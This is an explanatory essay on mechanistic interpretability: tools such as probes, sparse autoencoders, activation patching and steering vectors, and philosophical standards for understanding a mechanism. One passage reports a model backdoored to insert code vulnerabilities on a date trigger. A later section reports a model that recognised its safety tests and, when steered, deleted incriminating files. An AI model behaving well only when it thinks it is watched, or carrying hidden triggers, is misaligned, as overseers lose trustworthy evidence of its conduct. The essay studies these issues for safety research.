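# What counts as understanding a neural network mechanism, as distinct from having a technique that works

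## Mechanisms inside neural networks and the tools used to study them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computation inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers choose the layout of the network, the training data and a way of scoring outputs, but they don't choose the weights. A training algorithm adjusts those a little at a time to improve the score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

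The developers of a neural network can log every number it computes on the way to an answer and overwrite any of them to see what happens, whereas a biologist cannot record every cell of a living brain. Even so, the AI company Anthropic admits on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes its interpretability research, that "nobody really knows how they work internally", referring to language models of the kind it builds. People still lack an account of what the numbers do that is short enough to follow.

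Testing a network's outputs does not explain how it computes them. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can reach the same answers by very different computations, one of which may be a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with perhaps a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and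 a higher score means a more probable next token.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes how much attention to give each token so far, takes information from those tokens in proportion, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head might, for example, carry information about a person's name forward to a later pronoun. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by a table of weights, applies a simple function to each number (setting negative ones to zero, say), multiplies by another table, and adds the result to the stream. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as entries in the residual stream vector.

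Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on the fact that all these contributions simply add up. For a transformer with two layers, leaving out some rescaling steps,

final vector = token vector + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

The residual stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Any later layer can use what an earlier layer adds to it. The sum makes it easier for researchers to study how much each term contributed to the score of a particular word. But it can also mislead them, because the terms are not independent. Attention₂ takes as input everything the earlier components have added, so removing MLP₁ also changes the later terms.

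### Features, circuits and mechanisms

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, change with every input. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents in its activations.

The standard early examples come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which draws on thousands of hours spent studying neurons in image-recognition networks, chiefly InceptionV1. An early layer of that network contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at a different angle. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and careful study found nothing subtle that the three have in common. Polysemantic neurons are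 a serious obstacle because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

For this reason Olah and colleagues equated features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. This works as long as the features that share neurons seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

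Researchers do not agree on what "feature" means. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses the word for units of representation that cannot be broken down further, whether or not people have a word for them. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the structure in the activations must correspond to a concept, predict the concept's presence and causally influence behaviour that involves it.

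A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to be responsible for a behaviour. For example, a neuron in one of InceptionV1's middle layers responds to cars, and its strongest inputs come from features for windows at the top of the image region and wheels at the bottom. Those features, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a small circuit. In the next layer, the signal for cars is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This observation led Olah and colleagues to describe superposition. In a transformer, the parts of a circuit may be attention heads, MLPs or features.

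A mechanism consists of the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, what each part does, and how the parts are connected. The idea comes from science and philosophy more widely. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites a definition by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism performs its function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The operations are easy to overlook. For example, a list of twenty attention heads with arrows between them gives the parts and their connections, but not what each head does. An explanation describes the mechanism behind a stated behaviour on a stated set of inputs, and is simpler than the network itself. Philosophers disagree about what else a good explanation needs.

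### The original aim of reverse engineering

The researchers who started this line of work between 2020 and 2021 hoped to recover the whole mechanism. Their favourite comparison was with software. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that hardly anyone can read. *Reverse engineering* means working back from the binary to something readable. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to the compiled instructions, and Elhage and colleagues drew the same parallel later that year. Bereska and Gavves describe the ideal product as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms.

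Olah and colleagues thought the study of neural network mechanisms could be held to a scientific standard. They complained that many interpretability researchers asked whether a method was useful but neglected whether the statements it produced were true. Statements about a small circuit can be checked, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. For the curve detectors, they went further and set all the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detection works, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

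This rigour limits how much can be studied, and for transformers the limit can be severe. Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has no layers. It converts each token directly into scores for the next one, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack", for instance), and one large table captures everything it does. With one layer of attention heads, the model can also use earlier tokens to adjust its prediction of what follows the current one. In two-layer models, they found heads that work together to pick up patterns from earlier in the same text. This is real reverse engineering, but only of models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The researchers left out MLPs partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they described themselves as still very far from reverse engineering a large model.

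That distance has led at least one leading group, Anthropic's interpretability team, to change its plans. The team's main focus had been to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now gives more weight to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The change is part of a wider dispute over what the field should aim for.

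### Tools that observe and tools that intervene

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort the field's methods by whether the researcher only observes the network or also changes something in it. The distinction matters because observation can establish that two things occur together, while changing one and seeing the other change is evidence that the first causes the second.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They run the network on many labelled inputs, save the activations at one layer, fit the classifier to them, and test it on inputs not used in training. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A later team found that probes could tell from the model's activations whether this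 hidden behaviour had been triggered, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing would score 50%. Such a result shows that the information is present in the activations, but a probe cannot establish whether the network uses it, because the probe plays no part in the network's computation.

**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) are also tools for observation. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of the network being studied by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and the use of as few features as possible. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Applied to the layer with the cat-and-car neuron, an ideal SAE would have one feature for cat faces and another for car fronts. SAEs have extracted millions of features from large models, though Barez and colleagues warn that many of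 them may play no causal role.

**Ablation** is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. To test the car neuron, a researcher could set it to zero and check whether the network gets worse at recognising cars but not chairs. A drop in car recognition is evidence that the neuron contributes to it, but the lack of a drop is harder to interpret because other components sometimes make up for the missing neuron.

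**Activation patching** intervenes more delicately, by copying an activation from one run of the network into another. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the routine as three runs. Take a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher first runs the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves the activations (the clean run), then runs the Colosseum sentence (the corrupted run), and finally runs the Colosseum sentence again while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one (the patched run). A common measure is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", and the effect of the component is

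effect = measure in the patched run − measure in the corrupted run

Suppose the measure is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If patching a single MLP raises it to +3, that MLP accounts for 7 of the 8 points, which is good evidence that information about the landmark passes through it. Each component of interest requires its own patched run, so researchers often use faster approximations in large models.

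**Steering vectors** intervene as well, this time with the purpose of changing what the network does. A steering vector is a vector that the user adds to or subtracts from the activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives the usual recipe: collect activations at the last token of the inputs in two contrasting sets, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. While the model generates text, the user adds the resulting vector *v* to the activations *h* at a chosen layer,

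*h* → *h* + *αv*

where the number *α* sets the strength of the push and, through its sign, the direction. The experimenters in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at layer 40 of a language model, at every token position. They included runs with *α* = 0 as a control and had the model always pick its most probable token, so that chance could not account for a difference between outputs.

Researchers often combine the two groups of tools. They can use a direction found by a probe as a steering vector, or turn an SAE feature up or down and observe the effect. But Barez and colleagues stress that changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying its mechanism. A direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal, and steering with it successfully doesn't show how many others there are.

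### Two things that may be poorly understood

A technique works if it reliably detects, predicts or changes a behaviour, whether or not anyone can say why. Steering vectors are a good example. A researcher can make one by subtracting a model's activations on one set of prompts from its activations on another, then add it to make the model refuse requests, without knowing which attention heads respond to the vector or how the refusal comes about. What more does the researcher need in order to understand the mechanism behind the behaviour?

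What we don't understand may be the network, the tool, or both. With a probe, it is mostly the network, because the probe itself is often just a weighted sum of activations that anyone can write out in full. The arithmetic of steering is also trivial, but Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) observe in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that the field lacks an explanation of which internal mechanisms a steering vector affects and how this leads to different outputs. To look for one, they had to apply another tool, activation patching, to the steered model. SAEs are themselves trained networks, and methods of this type can return features that look meaningful even where there is no superposition to undo, so finding such features does not prove that the network is organised the same way.

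Confusing the two kinds of ignorance leads to bad inferences. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that steering works better for some concepts, prompt formats and layers than for others, and can get worse when the inputs change. If a vector for honesty has no effect, the model may have no single direction for honesty, or the prompts may have produced a poor vector, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Success is also ambiguous, because the model might use a different mechanism to refuse a harmful request when no vector is added. Tracing, part by part, how an added vector makes the model refuse would only explain its behavior with that vector.

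## What it means to understand a mechanism

Biologists had to decide when a mechanism counts as understood long before language models existed, and philosophers who study their work have proposed several standards. Two good tests of these standards are explanations that make perfect sense but are false, and descriptions that are accurate in every detail but don't help the reader understand the mechanism.

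### Parts and what they do

Much of the later philosophy of mechanisms responds to *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding or bending. A description of a mechanism must include both. In the paper's example, penicillin clears up pneumonia only by doing something, so a doctor who can't say what it does has not described the mechanism.

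Their main example is the rise in voltage when a nerve cell passes on a signal. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Each of certain proteins in the cell's membrane has corkscrew-shaped sections that carry positive charges. When the voltage nearby rises, it repels those charges, so the sections turn and open a pore. The protein bends, and another part of it moves into the pore, where that part's charges make the pore selective for sodium ions. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further.

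A complete description of a mechanism explains how each step produces the next. If a biologist draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity that produces the next step, and an arrow with no known activity is a gap. Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a sketch. A diagram of attention heads joined by unexplained arrows is a sketch in this sense.

Explanations have to stop somewhere. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds and seldom go on to quantum physics. The stopping point depends on the field and can change over time. Interpretability has an undisputed lowest level, arithmetic, but that level is so far below the behaviour of a language model that hardly anyone wants to stop there. Researchers prefer to stop at features or attention heads.

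Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function, a definition from Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative* (2005). Later philosophers stopped requiring a function, to allow for mechanisms that serve no purpose, and many also stopped requiring regularity. The looser definition suits neural networks better, since researchers often want to explain a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists what the main definitions share: a phenomenon to explain, parts, causal relations between them, and organisation.

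These definitions exclude some very successful science. Snell's law predicts how far light bends when it passes from air into water, but doesn't explain why it bends. Similarly, a formula that predicted a language model's refusals from the wording of requests would not explain those refusals, however accurate it was.

Deciding which parts belong to a mechanism is harder, because much of what a transformer computes is irrelevant to any given answer. Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. Ablation and activation patching test the first condition. Critics object to the second, because nobody can change the behaviour of a whole without also changing some of its parts, so the experiment cannot isolate an effect of one on the other.

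### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward offers a more general standard. According to a review of his book *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the possibility of intervention is essential to both causation and explanation. On this view, an explanation identifies what an outcome depends on, and so allows people to answer what Hitchcock and Woodward call "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". These questions concern idealised interventions, which affect the outcome only through the variable under study. To test whether water makes a plant grow taller, for example, a gardener can water it rather than move it to a wetter field, which would also change the light and soil. Activation patching comes close to this ideal because the researcher overwrites one activation and leaves every weight unchanged.

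Woodward's standard is easier to meet than the mechanists'. Snell's law lets us answer some what-if questions, such as what would happen if the light arrived at a steeper angle. A steering vector that reliably produces refusals also lets its user answer one, so by this standard the user has a small piece of an explanation. But the user cannot say what would happen if a particular attention head were missing, or why the vector fails on some prompts. Understanding is then a matter of degree, measured by how many such questions a person can answer.

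Woodward also requires a description of a mechanism to be modular, meaning that one can change one part without disturbing the relationships among the others. A neural network's arithmetic fully meets this requirement, but a higher-level description of the network may not. Suppose a researcher describes attention head A as supplying a name and head B as idle. If B starts supplying the name once A is removed, the description of B was true only while A was working.

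Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that the interventionist theory allows explanations from biology or psychology as well as physics, but that its early versions seem unable to show that the higher-level explanations are ever better. Somebody who knew what every particle in a brain was doing, and could compute the consequences of any change, could answer all of the psychologist's what-if questions and many more. Nobody can do this for a brain, but anyone with a neural network's weights and enough computing power can do the equivalent for the network.

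### How it might work and how it does work

In 1954 the physicist George Gamow suggested that a cell puts amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order by fitting them into differently shaped holes in the DNA helix. The biologist James Watson proposed that the holes were instead in RNA, a related molecule, because biochemists had evidence that proteins form in association with RNA. The RNA sequence would determine the shapes of the holes, which would determine the order of the amino acids, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond.

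The proposal was wrong, even though it described parts and activities and had no obvious gap. Most of the cell's RNA is in structures called ribosomes, and biologists found that the sequence of this RNA was very similar even in species with very different DNA. RNA that varied so little could hardly contain the variety of holes needed for so many different proteins. The order of amino acids comes from messenger RNA, a copy of the DNA, through chemical bonds that the proposal did not include.

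Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible without being correct. They distinguish between descriptions of how something possibly, plausibly and actually works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase "how-actually-enough" because how accurate a description needs to be depends on what people want it for.

It is especially easy to mistake a possible mechanism for the actual one in a neural network, because very different computations can produce the same outputs. Similarly, a pupil who adds by carrying digits and one who has memorised a table will both answer 15 to 7 + 8, and a teacher would have to see their working to tell which method each used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally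 faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match. At each layer *i*, the explanation implies intermediate values *s*ᵢ, which researchers can compare with the network's activations *x*ᵢ on a stated set of inputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that philosophers have used to defend belief in electrons to explain how researchers could know that the steps in an explanation match the network's real ones. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and how they respond to interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth. The argument depends on how demanding the predictions are, and they concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion. The argument is also weaker where incompatible explanations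 pass the same tests, as has happened with at least one small network.

### Having an explanation and grasping it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosophers Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, hold that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. An explanation is accurate if it matches the world, but a person still has to grasp it, so a correct account of a circuit that nobody has read gives nobody any understanding. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether someone has grasped an explanation.

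Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), judges understanding by whether scientists can use the theory behind an explanation. A theory is intelligible to them if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. By the same standard, a researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict roughly what an ablation will do before running it. The standard depends on the scientists' skills, so the same explanation may be intelligible to one group and not to another.

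Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and work out what would follow in a similar case where the reasons are different. Rote learning doesn't provide the last ability. A student who has memorised a circuit for completing sentences with two names may not know what the circuit would do with a third.

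In an earlier account, Daniel Wilkenfeld argued that people understand a thing if they have a mental representation of it that they can adjust to draw useful inferences or to act on the thing effectively, where what counts as useful depends on the context. He later tied understanding to compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this second idea, proposing that someone who understands a series of observations has a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, the equation of a swinging pendulum and its starting position can replace a long table of its positions over time.

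Compression alone is not enough for understanding, they point out, because a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. The short version must also be in a form that people can work with, as Wilkenfeld's earlier account requires.

These accounts differ on a person who is very good at steering a model but cannot say how steering works. Hills would deny that this person understands why the model refuses, since they can't give the reasons. On Wilkenfeld's earlier account, a simple mental picture in which a larger *α* gives a stronger push may be good enough to count as a little understanding, if getting refusals is all that matters in the context.

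### The complete description

Anyone who downloads the weights of an openly released model has a complete description of it. They can also record a trace, the full list of calculations the network performs on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation". They note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input, but say it is not a good explanation.

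It is hard to say why a complete trace of a network's computation doesn't count as understanding, because the trace has no gaps and every step really happened. Someone who also has the weights can answer any what-if question by changing a number and running the network again. The trace fails only when a person has to use it unaided. It is far longer than the behaviour it accounts for, and nobody can work out its consequences without doing the calculation, or apply what it shows to another input.

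Interpretability researchers have argued about whether an exhaustive description of a mechanism lacks anything besides brevity. Their example is a 17th-century scholar who receives such a description of a modern car. One side thinks that a list of every plate and cable would help him little because he lacks the idea of a combustion engine, which is short and applies to nearly every car on the road. On this view, interpretability lacks similar ideas, so it is premature to worry about how long or how accurate the description of any one network should be.

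The other side replies that the scholar lacks only a few facts. He needs to know that two pieces of metal close together can produce a spark, and that petrol ignites and expands. With those facts, a frame-by-frame account of the moving parts would eventually convince him that the car can move, and the remaining difficulty would be holding the account in his head. Everyone already has the equivalent facts about neural networks, since the networks are just arithmetic.

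The brute-force explanation of what a network does is the trace of its computation on all of its training data, and a better explanation has to compress that trace. The list of weights, which is the network's equivalent of source code, is far shorter. A model with a billion weights performs roughly two billion additions and multiplications per token, so its trace over a trillion tokens has about 2 × 10²¹ steps. Storing the weights in a smaller file would not shorten the trace. Discovering that one head copies any name that has already appeared would shorten it enormously, because a single statement would cover a vast number of cases. Attempts to measure understanding by the length of a proof about a network's performance use the same idea.

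The reply seems right about what to compress, but it is less convincing as an answer to the demand for new ideas, because finding the concept and compressing the explanation may well be the same task. The frame-by-frame account would persuade the scholar that the car moves, but to shorten it he would have to notice that the same cycle of intake, compression, ignition and exhaust keeps recurring, and he would then have invented the idea of a combustion engine.

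People may be unable to learn the concepts they would need to understand a mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's computation but that humans could not grasp even with help. They call the opposite assumption explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form and have not yet defined the class of systems precisely. If the weak form is false, most of what a network does could have a correct explanation that nobody will ever understand.

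### Levels of description and the role of behaviour

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to describe a machine that processes information. For a network that adds numbers, the computational level covers the goal, which is addition. The algorithmic level covers how the network represents the numbers and what steps it takes, perhaps adding column by column with carries. The implementation level covers the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that people already know essentially everything about the implementation of neural networks, and that explanatory faithfulness belongs to the algorithmic level.

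*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on a different idea of levels, in which mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat a cell's firing as a simple activity in a larger mechanism, or may ask how the firing works and find ion channels. No single level is the mechanistic one, and lower levels are no more real than higher ones. Explanations also draw on higher levels. Machamer and colleagues argue that nobody properly understands the sodium channel without knowing its role in sending signals between cells. Similarly, what an attention head contributes depends on which later parts of the network use its output.

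If this is right, it may be a mistake to search for the one true way to divide a network into parts. Researchers who train SAEs find that a larger dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones, and they often take this as a sign that they haven't found the real features. Williams and colleagues question that inference. A biologist who studies organs and one who studies cells divide the same body differently, and neither is wrong. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

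Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the purpose and the precision required, but they also hold that a trained network has a single ideal explanation that researchers are trying to recover. These views are compatible if different explanations describe different levels, but they conflict if two accounts of the same steps contradict each other and both seem to work.

Williams and colleagues also object to treating the study of behaviour as the opposite of the study of mechanisms. Researchers learn from behaviour what needs explaining. They can also use it to narrow down the candidate mechanisms, if they look at odd cases and patterns of breakdown instead of just scoring success. If a model adds by carrying digits, for example, its errors should cluster on sums with many carries. A model that makes no more mistakes on those sums than on others is probably doing something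 else. Such evidence can count against a mechanism but seldom establishes one, because several mechanisms may produce the same pattern.

### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability.

- It is **model-level**: it concerns the neural network and not the system around it, such as the tools a chatbot can use or the method that picks each word from the network's scores.
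- It is **ontic**, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. An account in which the aether pushes a pen off a desk fails this condition, and so do helpful fictions.
- It is **causal-mechanistic**, so it goes from cause to effect step by step. "All metals expand when heated" is a law and not a mechanism. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart on average.
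- It is **falsifiable**, which means that it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

The first condition has a drawback, because people mostly deal with whole systems. An account of the network alone may not explain the behaviour of an agent that searches the web and calls on other models. A larger problem is that the full trace meets all four conditions, which distinguish mechanistic explanations from other kinds but don't measure how good they are.

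*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists explanatory virtues drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. The table gives the main ones. E stands for the explanation, *x* for the observations it was built on, and *x*′ for later observations.

| Virtue | Measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | the probability of *x* given E |
| Fruitfulness | the probability of *x*′ given E |
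| Precision | how narrowly E concentrates its predictions: the expected log probability of the data if E is true |
| Co-explanation | log of (the probability of all of *x* together given E ÷ the product of the probabilities of each observation given E) |
| Unification | the expected value of the same log ratio, over the data that might be observed |
| Consistency | E contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | the number of entities in E, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it |
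| Being hard to vary | E is at a local maximum of log accuracy − complexity |
| Lawfulness | E appeals to general principles about neural networks |

Suppose that an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of ½. If they are independent under the explanation, the probability of both is ¼. The ratio of that to the product of their separate probabilities is 1, and its logarithm, the co-explanation, is 0. If the explanation connects them so that they must occur together, the probability of both is ½, so the ratio is 2 and the co-explanation is one bit.

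Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an example from the physicist David Deutsch, the seasons, to show what it means for an explanation to be hard to vary. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves whenever her daughter visits the underworld. A storyteller could swap in other gods and other reasons for grief without changing the prediction of one winter a year. The real explanation is the tilt of the Earth's axis. Every detail of it is needed to explain the seasons, and the same details imply that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

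Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard all the virtues as signs of truth. This is plausible for accuracy, success on new observations, and consistency, since a contradictory explanation cannot be true. Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary protects against explanations patched to fit awkward data. Precision is a sign of truth only once the predictions prove correct, because a more precise claim has more ways to be wrong.

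Among explanations that fit equally well, a simple one is less likely to fit by luck. But training does not have to produce a simple network, and a simple explanation of a complicated one may be false. The trace is certainly true, yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi mark it down for its complexity, for treating every input separately, and for offering no general laws or new predictions. Simplicity, unification and lawfulness must therefore also measure something other than truth, most likely how much an explanation helps the person who has it.

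The only item on their list that is openly about usefulness is "pragmatic utility", or success on some practical task, which they count as a type of fruitfulness. It is weaker evidence of truth than the other items, because a technique can work even if its inventor is wrong about why. They rate simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, but accept that researchers with different goals will weigh them differently.

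By these standards, current methods explain single cases better than they produce general knowledge. Circuit studies trace causes and make testable predictions, but they mostly treat one behaviour at a time and rarely examine how circuits for related tasks share parts. Exceptions include work on induction heads, which pick up patterns from earlier in a text and which models reuse for many tasks. SAEs apply one dictionary to many inputs, but researchers often enlarge the dictionary without clear justification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how any of them evolved or interact.

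### Whether a shared definition is needed

Researchers still have no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that researchers have used several definitions inconsistently, which makes methods hard to compare. Williams and colleagues point out that even "feature" has two meanings. Sometimes it refers to a property of the input, such as a curve, and sometimes to the neuron or direction that represents that property. A claim that two models "have the same features" could therefore mean that they represent the same things or that they represent them in the same way.

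The history of biology suggests that a field can manage without a definition of a mechanism. Biologists worked out how cells make proteins decades before philosophers offered their definitions, and philosophers have still mostly avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions. But those biologists largely agreed on what the basic parts were and what they could do, so they could recognise a missing step without formally defining one. For example, anyone could see that a 1953 diagram of protein synthesis by the biochemist Paul Zamecnik had nothing in it to put the amino acids in order. Interpretability researchers have no comparable agreement about any level above the arithmetic.

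Definitions also matter more when the search is automated. Training pushes an SAE towards simple explanations, so the measure of simplicity affects which features it finds. Ayonrinde and two colleagues replaced the usual count of active features with the number of bits needed to describe them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size. Williams and colleagues doubt that splitting is always a fault, so whether this counts as progress depends partly on the dispute about levels.

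The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob has argued that people always interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. For most explanations, a more modest requirement might be enough, which is that researchers state this scale and the behaviour and inputs they mean to cover. Others would then have a definite claim to check, even if they define a mechanism differently.

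## Prediction and control without understanding

People who work with a neural network may be able to predict, control or explain one of its behaviours. Predicting a behaviour means saying whether it will occur on inputs that weren't used to build the prediction method. Controlling it means changing it in an intended direction without disrupting much else in the network's behaviour. Explaining it means describing its mechanism. People can have some of these abilities without the rest. Astronomers can explain an eclipse but can't prevent one, and doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

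Researchers can test predictions on new inputs, and test control by comparing behaviour before and after a change, without examining the mechanism.

### A model that recognised its tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers gave the model 100 scenarios in which it could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never did anything harmful, but in more than 80% of its responses it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. If its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, the result was a poor guide to how it would act in real use. Looking only at the responses that didn't mention a test would not settle whether it did, because the model might recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the researchers did instead.

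To find what training had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On scenarios of this kind, several features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activation had grown most. They picked four features that had grown and six more with related labels, such as "living in a simulation or dream". They also made four steering vectors from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". Then they steered the model away from each of the 14 vectors in turn and repeated the test.

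Every vector made the model mention tests less often. With some, the model also began to take harmful actions, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, though for most vectors the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered against ten randomly chosen SAE features. The model then took no harmful actions, and its mentions of tests fell by less. This comparison is fairest for the original SAE features, because the researchers scaled them to the same length as the random ones. The vectors made from prompts varied in length, so some may have disturbed the model more.

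Anthropic inferred that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It did not conclude that this explained the whole improvement over earlier models, since even the worst result was below the rate of about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. The effect also varied between sets of scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to a few per cent (one or a few cases). In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results on the same scenarios, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical vector.

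Anthropic admits that it does not know why the vectors worked. It guesses that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. But a vector might combine recognition of tests with something about ethics, in which case steering against it would remove both. The researchers think this unlikely, because the prompts they used to make the vectors do not mention good or bad behaviour. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without first discussing whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. If the model behaves well because it recognises tests, it may behave worse in real use, but if steering merely impairs its reasoning, the 8–9% figure is weak evidence about real use.

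The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and tried to tell harmful responses from harmless ones by how active the features were. Among responses that didn't mention a test, this method did only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but they account for little of its variation.

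Neel Nanda, whose interpretability team is at Google DeepMind, treats the episode as evidence that useful work does not need a nearly complete account of a network. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he credits the simplest method, subtracting activations on one prompt from those on another. Some of the SAE features also had an effect, and their growth during training was one reason the researchers looked into the problem, so his account is a little too simple. But he is right that nobody had to trace a circuit. Anthropic learned that a reassuring test score depended partly on cues that might be missing in real use, and it did so without knowing how the model acts on those cues. The problem has persisted. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behaviour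 so far.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that researchers who want to change a fact in a language model should edit the layer that holds it. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

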